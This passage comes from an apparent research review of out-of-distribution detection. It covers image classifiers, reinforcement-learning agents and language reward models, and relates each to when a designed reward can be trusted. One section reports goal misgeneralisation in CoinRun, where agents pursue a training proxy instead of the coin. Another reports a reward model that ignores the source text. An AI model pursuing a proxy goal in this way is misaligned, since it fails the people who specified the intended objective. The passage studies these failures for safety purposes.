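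Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by including, in each near-OOD group, a data set from the same source as the training images. But their ImageNet groups depend on how well detectors perform, and the data sets that are hard for one detector may be easier for another. Gram, which uses unusual correlations between a network's internal signals, has a full-spectrum AUROC of 63.4% on NINCO, a near set, and 58.4% on iNaturalist, a far set, when the training data are the 200-class subset. The near set is therefore easier for Gram, and detectors with different weaknesses could have produced a different grouping.

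On the two-route lawn, training ID is ordinary dirt and grass, and covariate-shifted ID is the same dirt darkened by rain. Lava under a dull brown crust would be near-OOD because it looks like dirt, and a bright blue tarpaulin would be far-OOD. But the penalty is 10 for crossing the lava and zero for crossing the tarpaulin. A detector with typical benchmark results would stop the robot at the tarpaulin more reliably than at the lava.

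## Experiments that separate the two shifts: what detectors respond to

The tarpaulin and the crusted lava are both new to the robot, but the tarpaulin also looks much stranger. Benchmarks similarly mix class and appearance, because their photographs of new classes often come from a different collection than the training images, with its own cameras, framing and subjects. A detector can therefore score well by responding to the collection's style. Researchers need test images that change the class but keep the style the same to find out what the detector responds to.

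### New classes in a familiar style

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD for this purpose. Their training data are the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K, and they took new classes from ImageNet-21K, whose images were gathered by the same procedure. Many of the classes that seem new overlap with the training classes. "Frozen dessert" includes the training class "ice cream", so Yang and colleagues removed every class above or below a training class in the WordNet tree. They also removed all organisms, because the tree is unreliable there. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, for example, but is not listed above "cattle". Finally, they removed classes that a broader reading of the training labels would cover, like the cat.

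They then spent 20 hours comparing the remaining candidates with neighbouring training classes by eye. They removed candidates that people can't tell from a training class in a photograph, as with violas and violins, and candidates that appear alongside one, as with aqualungs and scuba divers. They spent six more hours checking for mislabelled images, which left 31,807 images from 637 classes. The set is unusually clean, but it contains no new animals or plants, so it can't be used to test how a detector would handle a fox.

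Yang and colleagues compared the set of new classes with ImageNet-R, which contains renditions of known classes. Renditions might be easier to flag because they lie further from the training photographs, so the researchers matched the two sets for distance. They measured each image's distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K photograph, using features from a network that had not been trained on ImageNet, and divided each set into 100 groups of images at similar distances. At the same distance, the energy score, ViM and ReAct flagged renditions more readily than new classes. For the energy score, the fitted line starts at an AUROC of 85.0–87.4% for renditions and 75.5–77.9% for new classes (95% confidence intervals). For MSP, the maximum softmax probability, the two intervals overlap.

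The matching depends on the network that supplies the distances. That network learned to give altered copies of the same photograph similar features, so the distances may understate changes of style, which could explain some of the gap.

In another test, they zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. Before the zoom, all three detectors ranked it as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Afterwards, the classifier still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence, higher than its confidence on 95.3% of those images. But the energy score now ranked the ostrich as more familiar than only 83.7% of them, ViM 61.6% and ReAct 61.4%.

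The test on untrained networks is more systematic than the ostrich example. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so no image is in-distribution for it, and a good detector should have an AUROC of about 50%. Yang and colleagues tried seven detectors on five such networks. The detectors flagged blurred images as novel and tended to classify noisy images and renditions as familiar. They performed at chance only on ImageNet-OOD. Some of their response to style therefore comes from the structure of the network and the score rather than from training.

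The main comparison covers nine detectors, with results averaged over 13 trained convolutional networks. Apart from the last column, the table gives the AUROC for new-class detection. An AUROC below 50% means the detector usually rates a changed image of a known class as more novel than a photograph of a new class.

| Detector | Ordinary photos vs OpenImage-O | Ordinary photos vs ImageNet-OOD | Corrupted photos vs ImageNet-OOD | Renditions vs ImageNet-OOD | Sketches vs ImageNet-OOD | Failure detection, ordinary photos and ImageNet-OOD |
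|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% | 86.9% |
| Max-Logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 52.3% | 40.4% | 41.0% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% | 83.1% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 55.4% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 84.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 51.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% | 81.0% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% | 82.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 65.9% |
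| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 41.4% | 35.0% | 36.9% | 65.7% |
| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% | 55.0% |

Every detector is below chance for renditions and sketches, and MSP, the oldest and simplest, is the least affected. On OpenOOD v1.5, the classifier's low accuracy on changed images partly justified flagging them. That justification doesn't apply here, because Yang and colleagues also counted flags on correctly labelled images alone. Of those images, MSP flags 18% of ordinary photographs, 42% of renditions and 54% of corrupted images when the threshold is set to catch 75% of ImageNet-OOD. ViM flags 22%, 69% and 85%.

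### Where the newer detectors' gains come from

On OpenImage-O, an older set of new-class images, ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points, ViM beats it by 4.3 and Max-Logit beats it by 3.3. On ImageNet-OOD, no detector beats MSP by more than 0.9 points. Style explains part of the difference, since OpenImage-O comes from a different source than ImageNet. When Yang and colleagues looked at the images on which detectors disagreed most with MSP, they found that ViM tended to flag pictures resembling textures, and ASH-B pictures resembling text.

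The small gains that remain on ImageNet-OOD come from known classes. If the classifier labels a share a of the familiar images correctly, then

AUROC = a · AUROC_correct + (1 − a) · AUROC_wrong,

where AUROC_correct compares new classes with correctly labelled familiar images and AUROC_wrong compares them with mislabelled ones. MSP scores 86.9% on the first comparison and 54.7% on the second, while Max-Logit scores 86.3% and 61.8%. With a = 0.76, the totals are 79.2% for MSP and 80.4% for Max-Logit. Max-Logit is no better at distinguishing new classes from images the classifier gets right. It comes out ahead by accepting more of the familiar images that the classifier gets wrong.

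Max-Logit is better than MSP at detecting new classes but worse at detecting failures. The AUROC for distinguishing correct from mistaken labels falls from 86.4% with MSP to 77.7% with Max-Logit. MSP has the highest failure-detection score on every pair of data sets that Yang and colleagues tested.

### One axis for class, another for appearance

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* makes a similar comparison, but treats an alarm for either kind of shift as useful. Its bird tests separate the two most clearly. A classifier learns some of the 200 species in a standard collection of photographs. Unseen species then test semantic shift, and known species pasted onto new backgrounds test covariate shift. When the detector scores images by the maximum logit, the largest of the classifier's raw class scores, its AUROC is 88.3% for easy unseen species and 79.3% for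 hard ones. For known birds on new backgrounds, it is 81.9% and 75.2% on the two splits. A detector that flags unseen species this well will therefore also flag many known birds when the background is new.

The paper recommends the maximum logit and the energy score because they reflect the overall strength of a network's response, which is usually weaker for unfamiliar images. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. Raw scores (logits) of (12, 12, 0) and (3, 3, −9) both give the top two classes about 50% each, although the network responded much more strongly in the first case, where the maximum logit is 12 rather than 3.

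But the advantage is almost entirely in detecting covariate shift. Across the large-scale tests, the average AUROC for covariate shift is 75.5% with MSP, 77.9% with the maximum logit and 78.1% with the energy score. For semantic shift, the three scores differ by at most 0.1 points. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that the newer scores respond more to style without detecting more new classes.

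Outlier exposure also does much worse in the large-scale tests. This method trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on a separate collection of outlier images. With CIFAR-10 as training data and MSP as the score, it raises the average AUROC on six OOD sets from 93.4% to 98.6%. With the larger data sets and the maximum logit as the score, it lowers the average from 82.7% under ordinary training to 78.9% when the outliers are scenery, and to 71.5% when they are a large collection of varied photographs.

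The difference seems to come from how closely the training outliers resemble the test images. In the small-scale tests, the images most similar to an OOD image tended to be among the training outliers, but in the large-scale tests they often were not. Performance also fell as the distance between the outliers and the OOD images grew. For example, if a robot's designer trained a detector with pictures of flower beds and ponds as outliers, it might detect vegetable patches well but lava poorly.

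The paper also proposes a measure, outlier-aware accuracy, that combines detection with classification. It counts an image as a success if the system accepts it and labels it correctly, or flags it when the label would have been wrong. Flagging the foggy lawn would therefore count as a success. Averaged over thresholds, MSP scores 66.1%, the maximum logit 65.8% and the energy score 65.5%, so the advantage of the newer scores disappears once unnecessary flags count as errors.

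### Uncertainty and distance

These experiments don't rule out a better score that would solve the problem, but Li and colleagues argue that no score can do so if it uses only a classifier trained on familiar classes. A network can learn to tell cars from trucks without learning what distinguishes both from dogs, so we cannot determine from its uncertainty or its feature distances whether an image comes from a different distribution.

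To show that uncertainty is not the same as unfamiliarity, Li and colleagues used ImageNet photographs that human annotators judged to contain several known objects. Networks are often uncertain about these images because more than one label is correct, but the images come from the same source as the training data. Detectors based on class scores separated these images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

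For feature distance, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks to 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and a distance-based detector had an AUROC of 53.7%. This is close to what one would expect from Long and colleagues' theorem about dogs, cats and vehicles, although the theorem concerns a linear classifier's outputs and this network is not linear.

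Li and colleagues gave a distance-based detector the new-class images in advance, so that it could keep only the directions in feature space most useful for detecting them. Its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But for one network, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at detecting textures and plants. A designer who doesn't know what novelty to expect can't choose these directions beforehand, just as she can't choose a reward weight for terrain she hasn't thought of.

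They also tested the usual remedies.

| Remedy | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combining class scores with feature distance | ViM, and a simple sum of two scores | Better on textures for some networks, with no consistent gain on other sets |
| Outlier exposure | A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with extra outlier images | Better on most new-class sets but not on handwritten digits; accuracy on changed images of known classes fell by over 10% |
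| Modelling uncertainty about the network's weights | A classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, with growing amounts of training data | Detection got worse as the familiar data increased |
| Adding an "unseen" class | Keyboards and porcupines as known classes, cups and skyscrapers as "unseen" | Worked for bottles and cans, but not for hamsters and mice |
| Larger networks and more training data | Twelve networks of increasing size | Steady improvement, but over 5% error remained on ImageNet-OOD because familiar and new images had similar features |
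| Generative models, which estimate how probable an image is | Several models, including a diffusion model | A better fit to the familiar images did not reliably improve detection |

Weight uncertainty fails because enough pictures of airplanes, dogs and trucks leave only one plausible set of weights. The uncertainty then vanishes, even though there are as many unfamiliar things in the world as before.

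Li and colleagues explain the last result with a one-dimensional example. Suppose familiar readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and novel readings follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. An accurate model of the familiar data scores readings as more novel the farther they are from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, scores higher readings as more novel. Its AUROC is about 92% because the novel readings happen to lie on the right, but nobody could choose this model deliberately without knowing that in advance.

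The argument is convincing about why these errors occur, but less so about how large they must be. Li and colleagues estimate the unavoidable error by training a linear classifier to separate familiar from novel features in the network's final layers. A non-linear classifier, or one with access to earlier layers, might separate them better. A score can also be useful without measuring novelty directly. MSP distinguishes ImageNet-OOD from correctly labelled familiar images with an AUROC of 87%, which may be enough if a wrong answer does little harm.

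Li and colleagues say that the right level of detail for describing the data depends on the user's definition of OOD and may be hard to specify even when that definition is known. This is their most important point for rewards, because for a robot the right level depends on the intended reward. Suppose half the familiar images show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds. A model that tracks breeds will give each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so dogs will look much more novel than cats. If the user wants to detect other species, the model should track only "dog" and "cat".

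### Detectors that report the kind of shift

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) accepts much of this criticism and replaces the single score with many measurements. It proves that for any score that gives different images the same value, there are two different OOD distributions with the same distribution of scores as the familiar data. The proof takes images that share a score and changes their relative frequencies in two different ways, keeping the total frequency at each score the same. On the lawn, if lava and paint both score 0.8, replacing one with the other doesn't change the distribution of scores.

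Its method, DISC, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. DISC adds noise to an image at several strengths, has the model remove it, and compares the noisy and cleaned versions at each strength. It compares their pixels, local structure, texture, frequency patterns and similarity as measured by another network. Different shifts affect different measurements, so the measurements together may identify the shift even if no single one does.

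A small classifier then learns to identify an image's source from these measurements. With ImageNet as the familiar data, it is correct 62% of the time, compared with 34% for a classifier given all the standard detectors' scores. With CIFAR-10, the figures are 71.3% and 70.8%. On some data, therefore, the standard scores together can do about as well as the diffusion measurements, although each alone does much worse.

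The proof also applies to DISC if different images can share the whole list of measurements. A longer list makes such collisions less likely but may still fail to separate the cases that matter. More importantly, DISC treats each data set or type of corruption as a separate family, and needs labelled examples of each to name it, rather than learning "semantic" and "covariate" as general categories. Without labels, it can sort images into clusters (with 48% accuracy on ImageNet), but someone still has to decide which clusters are harmless.

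Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the classifier's internal activity instead. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity of one layer as a long list of features, only a limited number of which can be active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as "spiders on a web". At each of several layers, their method, SAID, measures how similar an image's active features are to the average for the class the network predicts. It then averages these similarities across the layers.

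On a vision transformer, a common type of image network, SAID averages 92.4% AUROC across eight new-class sets, compared with 89.4% for the next best method. On the older ResNet-50, its lead is only 0.3 points, and on SSB-hard it scores 64.3%, compared with 72.5% for the maximum logit. Using intermediate layers gives better results on every data set than using the final layer alone, which supports the suspicion that the final layers discard useful information.

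SAID also flags changed images of known classes, using the same score, so the score can't be used to tell which kind of shift has occurred. Neither can the layer where a shift is easiest to detect. Textures (new classes) and ImageNet-C (covariate shift) are both easier to detect in earlier layers, while NINCO (new classes) and ImageNet-R (renditions of known classes) are easiest to detect in the final layer. The difference between early and late layers seems to be one of fine detail versus overall form, rather than appearance versus meaning.

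Karmacharya and colleagues also had a vision-language model name the features and judge whether the active ones suited each image. The active features suited familiar images better than either kind of shifted image, especially in later layers. They recommend using this method to diagnose a shift, and warn that a mismatch in a late layer may have begun in an earlier one. The method could help a designer understand why the robot stopped, for instance if a strip of ground activates features named "glowing" or "painted". She would still have to tell the robot which of those properties affects the reward.

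### How many alarms would matter

Detectors' responses to harmless changes matter more when those changes are common. In a hypothetical example, a robot visits 10,000 states, and a detector flags 90% of the reward-relevant novelties, 40% of the harmless novelties and 5% of everything else.

| Kind of state | States | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-relevant novelty | 100 | 90% | 90 |
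| Harmless novelty | 2,000 | 40% | 800 |
| Familiar state | 7,900 | 5% | 395 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1,285 |

Only 90 of the 1,285 flags, or 7%, matter. Removing every false alarm on familiar states would raise this share to 90 of 890, or 10%. Flagging 5% of harmless novelties instead of 40% would raise it to 90 of 585, or 15%. A test that left out the harmless novelties would have given a misleading share of 90 of 485, or 19%.

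A 7% chance of trouble can still justify a detour, since the threshold on the two-route lawn was a 3% chance of lava. If the worst possible loss were 1 instead of 10, the threshold would be 30%, and the robot would do better to ignore these flags. If the robot instead calls the owner at every flag, only about one visit in 14 will matter, and she may well switch the detector off.

The image experiments make it plausible that a robot that recognises terrain with this kind of network would often flag harmless novelties. Its detector would probably respond to zoom, blur and drawing style in much the same way, whatever reward the designer had written. But the experiments can't show how often the robot would flag harmless novelties, because some covariate shifts, like the fog, are reward-relevant, and some new classes, like the paving, are harmless.

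A version of ImageNet-OOD for rewards would need novelties that are equally unusual but have different intended rewards, such as paving and crusted lava. Yang and colleagues could settle doubtful cases by looking at the photographs, because people largely agree on what an ostrich is. But lawn owners may disagree about whether a robot should cross a bed of clover, so each owner would need a different test set.

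A network trained to predict reward might also learn different features from one trained on object labels. It could learn to ignore paint colour, or heat, if that feature varied during training without affecting the reward. Image benchmarks also present the same pictures whatever the detector does, whereas a robot that stops at a strip of blue paint changes which states it visits next.

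## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so researchers test novelty detectors for agents on whole runs instead of single images. They typically let a trained agent act, change something partway through, and check whether the novelty score rises. They can't describe the change as a new class or a new appearance of an old class, because a run has no class labels.

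Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, propose two replacements. A *sensory anomaly*, which they compare to covariate shift, changes the observations the agent receives but not how the environment behaves, as when a camera becomes noisy. A *semantic anomaly*, which they compare to semantic shift, changes the transition rule T(s′ | s, a), as when gravity becomes stronger.

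Neither definition involves the reward. If the owner fits the lawn robot with larger wheels, each command carries it farther, which is a semantic anomaly. But the short route still crosses only dirt, so it is still the right route as long as the robot can steer. Fog is a sensory anomaly, and it lowered the robot's reward by 0.1 by hiding two cells of grass.

The comparison with classifiers is also inexact, because new dynamics can change which action is best in a familiar state. For a classifier, the equivalent would be an old picture with a new correct label, which the label-set definition of semantic shift excludes. Lava may fit neither of the new definitions. If the robot drives over lava as easily as over dirt and its camera works normally, the observations and dynamics follow the same rules as before, and the only important difference is in the intended reward.

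### A pole on a cart

Boult and colleagues measured how far an environment can change without affecting an agent's performance. They used CartPole, a standard simulated task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The loss at each step is 0 while the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre, and 1 otherwise. The agent observes the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole, but not gravity, the strength of its pushes or any other force on the cart.

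Boult and colleagues used an agent with a fixed internal simulation of the ordinary world. At each step, the agent simulates a push in each direction and chooses the one that should leave the pole closest to upright. The researchers changed the world without updating this simulation. To measure dissimilarity, they started from the same observation and action in both worlds and took the average squared difference between the next observations. They also recorded the average reward, which is 1 minus the average loss.

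Dissimilarity grew with changes in the strength of the pushes and with the addition of a constant horizontal force on the cart. Reasonable changes in push strength or gravity left the agent's performance intact, even though its simulation was now wrong. The agent failed only near the extremes, where a push was too weak to counter gravity or strong enough to tip the pole past the limit at once. The reward fell further, however, as the horizontal force grew.

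Boult and colleagues explain that a horizontal force directly affects which action the agent should choose. If the force pushes the cart to the right, the agent should probably push left. An agent that misjudges the strength of its pushes will predict the wrong pole angle, but it can still tell which push is better.

A detector based on dissimilarity would therefore flag both kinds of change. To separate them, Boult and colleagues used regret, the agent's loss minus the loss of the best action in the changed world. Regret was zero for the changes that left performance intact and positive for the horizontal force.

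An agent can still fail with zero regret. When the horizontal force is stronger than the agent's pushes, the pole falls whatever the agent does. Even the best available action fails, so the formula gives zero regret. Farid and colleagues' criterion would flag this case because the agent does worse than before.

The experimenters could use regret to separate the harmless changes from the harmful ones because they knew the loss exactly. They set the limits on the pole and the cart, and nothing else mattered, so the designed reward was the intended reward in every version of the world. The experiment tested only whether the agent could still perform well. If the cart also carried a full glass of water that wasn't part of the reward, stronger pushes might keep the pole upright but spill the water, and the measured regret would still be zero.

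### Changing the noise

Nasvytis and colleagues object that earlier tests mostly used faults that were independent from one step to the next or constant over time. A smudge on a lens, by contrast, produces related errors for many steps in a row. In their tests, the noise Y_t at step t is at first purely random, Y_t = ε_t. At a random moment in each run, it changes to one of two patterns,

Y_t = φY_{t−1} + ε_t or Y_t = φY_{t−2} + ε_t,

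where φ controls how strongly the noise depends on its earlier values. The magnitude of the noise stays the same. For sensory anomalies, the experimenters add the noise to the agent's observations. For semantic anomalies, they add it to the state itself before each transition. The tasks are CartPole, a simulated arm called Reacher and, for the sensory tests, a two-link pendulum called Acrobot. Every step after the change of pattern counts as anomalous, so a detector gets credit for any high score there.

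Their detector, DEXTER, takes the last ten values of each observed quantity and computes hundreds of statistics, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It scores these with isolation forests, which split the data at random and treat a point as unusual if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the rest. The main baseline is PEDM, an earlier method by Haider and colleagues that predicts the next state and uses the prediction error as its score.

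DEXTER had the best AUROC in 28 of the 30 sensory and semantic tests. On CartPole with medium sensory noise of the first pattern, it reached 89%, compared with 60% for PEDM. A prediction model is poorly suited to this test because each error looks ordinary and only the sequence is unusual. On older tests with sudden, severe faults, the ranking mostly reversed. When a strong external force acted on CartPole, PEDM reached 100% and DEXTER 56%.

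Nasvytis and colleagues call the noise light, medium or strong according to whether it lowers the agent's total reward by about 1%, 25% or 50%. These figures are for agents trained and tested with the uncorrelated noise that is present from the start, so they don't measure how much reward is lost to the anomaly, which is the change in the noise's pattern. A detector gets the same credit whether the change it flags ruins the run or makes no difference.

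Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, repeated most of these tests with a much simpler detector. DEEDEE replaces DEXTER's statistics with the average over the last ten steps and a measure of how similar the latest value is to the others. Its average AUROC is 85.5% over the 12 sensory tests on CartPole and Reacher, compared with 80.6% for DEXTER, and 79.1% over the 12 semantic tests, compared with 69.7%. Training takes about two seconds instead of 20 minutes.

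Aljaafari and colleagues suggest that different anomalies may affect an agent's observations in similar ways, and they ask whether DEEDEE can distinguish patterns of noise or only detects that noise has appeared. If the effects are similar, anomalies are easier to detect but harder to diagnose. A camera fault and a change in the dynamics may shift the same two numbers in the same way, so a designer who looked only at the score could not tell them apart. As in the DEXTER study, any alarm after the onset of an anomaly counted as correct, and the reward function never changed.

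### Faults in a recording

The most recent benchmark shows the missing connection with reward most clearly. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on LunarLander, in which an agent lands a small spacecraft. They used one trained policy for every run and introduced nine faults, each starting at step 166 of at most 500. They edited five of the faults into recordings of completed runs and applied the other four while the agent was flying.

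| Fault | Where it enters | Best AUROC of any detector |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | Recording | 99.9% |
| Readings that drop to zero | Recording | 99.8% |
| Readings shuffled over time | Recording | 99.9% |
| Sudden shift and wider spread in all readings | Recording | 99.7% |
| Delayed readings | Recording | 69.7% |
| Engine control that sticks | Live run | 91.9% |
| Every change of state enlarged | Live run | 92.7% |
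| The same, but only when the agent fires the main engine | Live run | 63.6% |
| The same, but growing gradually | Live run | 86.9% |

In the first five cases, the policy never received the corrupted readings, so it flew exactly as it would have without the fault and earned the same reward. The four faults that detectors found easiest are all in this group, so the highest scores in the benchmark are for detecting faults that had no effect on the landing. Noisy readings could matter to a real lander that acted on them, but a recording altered afterwards can't show how much. The faults introduced during flight can change the landing, but Mittag and colleagues don't report how much they reduce the reward.

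Novelty scores often drift during a run even when nothing is wrong, so a detector can appear successful just because late steps look different from early ones. In their benchmark, Mittag and colleagues therefore compare each score after a fault begins with the score at the same step of a fault-free run with the same random seed. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, had an AUROC of 90.1% before this correction and 53.9% after it.

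AUROC also doesn't measure how quickly a detector raises an alarm. PEDM was the best detector for enlarged changes of state, but at its chosen threshold it took an average of 297 steps out of a possible 334 to raise an alarm, which would be too late to be much use to a robot heading toward lava.

The same researchers extended the work to six environments, ten policies in each and 15 detectors. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, train one model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another to recover the previous state from the next one. If q_f and q_r are the probabilities the two models assign, the basic measurement at step t is

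i_t = log q_f(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) − log q_r(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t).

ACTI's score is the distance of i_t from its usual value at that step, averaged over the last 20 steps. Some transitions are hard to predict in either direction, and the subtraction was meant to cancel this difficulty. ACTI's average AUROC is 95.8%, compared with 91.7% for PEDM. But a version without the backward model has about the same AUROC and raises the alarm two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler version. The advantage over PEDM seems to come from the smoothing and from the comparison with each step's usual value.

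The researchers fixed the severity of each fault before running any detector, so that they couldn't choose convenient faults. They measured severity by how much a fault changed the data, for instance by how far the states moved from those of the run without a fault. This is a fair way to compare detectors but a poor guide to harm, because a harmless bright tarpaulin on the lawn would count as a severe fault and dangerous crusted lava as a mild one.

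Their study also contains the only test of the four in which the reward changed. The experimenters altered only the recorded rewards. None of the 15 detectors uses the reward, so every score stayed the same. A control detector that did use it reached an AUROC of 96% for the largest change. Mittag and colleagues meant the test as a check on which inputs the detectors use. The control would detect a broken score counter but not the lava on the short route, because the designed reward there is an ordinary 1.0.

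In all four studies, any alarm after the onset counted as correct, and the experimenters never varied the intended reward or let it differ from the designed one. The results are evidence that detectors can notice altered sensors and dynamics, sometimes within a dozen steps, but the studies did not test whether an alarm is more likely when the reward is misleading. Testing that would require matched cases like the paving and the crusted lava. For instance, a lander could come down on a pad with a harmless new marking in some runs, and on a pad with someone's equipment on it in others.

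### A coin in the wrong place

An agent can also have the opposite problem, failing even though its reward is right. In the platform game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through computer-generated levels and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin. The agents still jumped over obstacles well, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents kept their skills but pursued a goal that had matched the right one only in training.

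The designed reward pays for the coin wherever it is, which is also what the designer wants. The reward error is therefore zero in every state. So is the decision regret ρ, because ρ assumes that the agent takes ξ_R, the path with the highest designed reward. These agents didn't. If ξ_π is the path the policy actually takes and ξ* is the best one by the intended reward, the total loss splits into two parts:

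R*(ξ*) − R*(ξ_π) = [R*(ξ*) − R*(ξ_R)] + [R*(ξ_R) − R*(ξ_π)].

The first bracket is ρ, the loss from relying on the designed reward, and the second is the loss from a policy that doesn't maximise that reward. In the table, the coin is worth 1 and the lava example comes from the two-route lawn.

| Case | Loss from the reward | Loss from the policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin moved, agent runs past it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
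| Lava on the short route, robot plans with the designed reward | 9.7 | 0 | 9.7 |
| Lava on the short route, robot always takes the long route out of habit | 9.7 | −9.7 | 0 |

In the last row, the two faults cancel out. The robot's reward favors the short route, and the robot avoids the lava only because its training went badly. A designer who looked only at the total would conclude that nothing was wrong.

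The two kinds of loss also need different remedies. More training with the same reward can fix the CoinRun agent, provided the coin is not always in the same place. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it at random in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer. More training with the same reward would not help the robot that plans its way into the lava. Its owner has to correct the reward, or at least tell the robot not to rely on it there. In the third row, such training could remove the robot's habit and so turn the case into that of the second row.

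The relevant-feature definition doesn't make this distinction. It counts the change as reward-relevant because the intended reward depends on where the coin is, and the coin is now somewhere it never was in training. An alarm would be useful, but it would lead the designer to inspect a reward function that has nothing wrong with it.

### New to the policy or new to the designer

Safety engineers make a related distinction. They specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which they claim a system is safe, and Hodge and colleagues point out that a trained model covers only part of it. For a car built for Europe, a rare European traffic sign may be inside the domain but too uncommon in the training images for the model to learn, while a Chinese sign is outside the domain. If the CoinRun designer meant the agent to find coins anywhere, the moved coin is like the rare European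 sign. Lava is like the Chinese sign, because the lawn robot's designer never considered it.

The detectors in the four studies learn from an agent's ordinary runs, so they measure what is new relative to those runs. To measure what is new to the designer, a detector would need a record of the situations she considered when she wrote the reward. These two kinds of novelty can differ greatly when a program generates the training environments. A simulator might produce 100,000 lawns, some with strips of glowing ground, while the designer looks at ten. A detector trained on the policy's runs would then not flag glowing ground, even though nobody had decided what it was worth.

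Even when the policy is at fault, its internal state may not reliably show when it is in an unfamiliar situation and needs help. In a later CoinRun study, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024) let the agent ask a supervisor for help. This improved its performance, but the methods that relied on the agent's internal state tended to request help only after it had made a mistake. Further analysis suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all.

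This resembles the result of Long and colleagues that classifiers ignore differences they don't need for predicting their labels. An agent that always finds the coin at the end of the level doesn't need to represent the coin separately from the end of the level, so a detector that reads the agent's internal features may miss the change that matters. A detector that used the inputs to the reward function would at least register the coin's position, because the reward depends on it. It would not help with the lava, because the lawn robot's reward function receives lava as "dirt".

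## Experiments with learned reward models for language

A reward function for text can avoid the lawn robot's perception problem because it receives the complete prompt and response instead of a label such as "dirt". But nobody can specify by hand what makes an answer good, so developers train a second network, the reward model, on human comparisons. Features that never differed between the compared answers can then cause the same problem as lava, because the training data contains no evidence of how they should affect the reward.

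Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe the usual procedure. Developers start from a language model that they have already trained on example answers, called the SFT model (for supervised fine-tuning). They add a layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. Raters look at two responses to the same prompt and choose one. Training then makes their choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula,

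P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ),

where y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%, and so do scores of 102 and 101. The comparisons therefore don't fix a zero point, which is the same difficulty that reward error had on the lawn.

Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward used to train the language model.

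The reward model's score is the designed reward, and the intended reward is what careful raters would think of the response. Rewording an answer without changing its quality is the closest analogue of a harmless covariate shift, and it should leave the score unchanged. A response of a kind the raters never judged, such as a formal proof when they only compared chatty explanations, is more like a new class. A system should trust the score less for the proof, although the proof may be good.

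### Translated and scrambled text

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of both a reward model and a novelty detector in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project and pairs of summaries that people had ranked. To shift the text, they translated the prompts, the summaries or both from English into French, Spanish or German. They measured accuracy, the share of pairs that the model ranks as people did, and expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

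| Prompt | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE | Detection AUROC | Detection FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 77.1% | 60.2% |

Translating the summaries hurt the reward model's performance much more than translating the prompts did. Both summaries in a pair were in the same language, so a good translation should preserve which one is preferred, even though an English reader might well like a French summary less.

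In a second test, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the summaries, with a probability they could raise gradually. The model's accuracy fell as they scrambled more of the text. With moderate scrambling, its confidence fell more slowly than its accuracy, so it was overconfident. With heavy scrambling, its confidence fell closer to its accuracy, and it was better calibrated than on the original text. They warn that people's original rankings may no longer apply to text that is mostly nonsense, so the result for moderate scrambling is more useful.

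Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected. This suggests that the reward model scored summaries largely without using the source text. If so, it would have trouble detecting a fluent summary of the wrong story.

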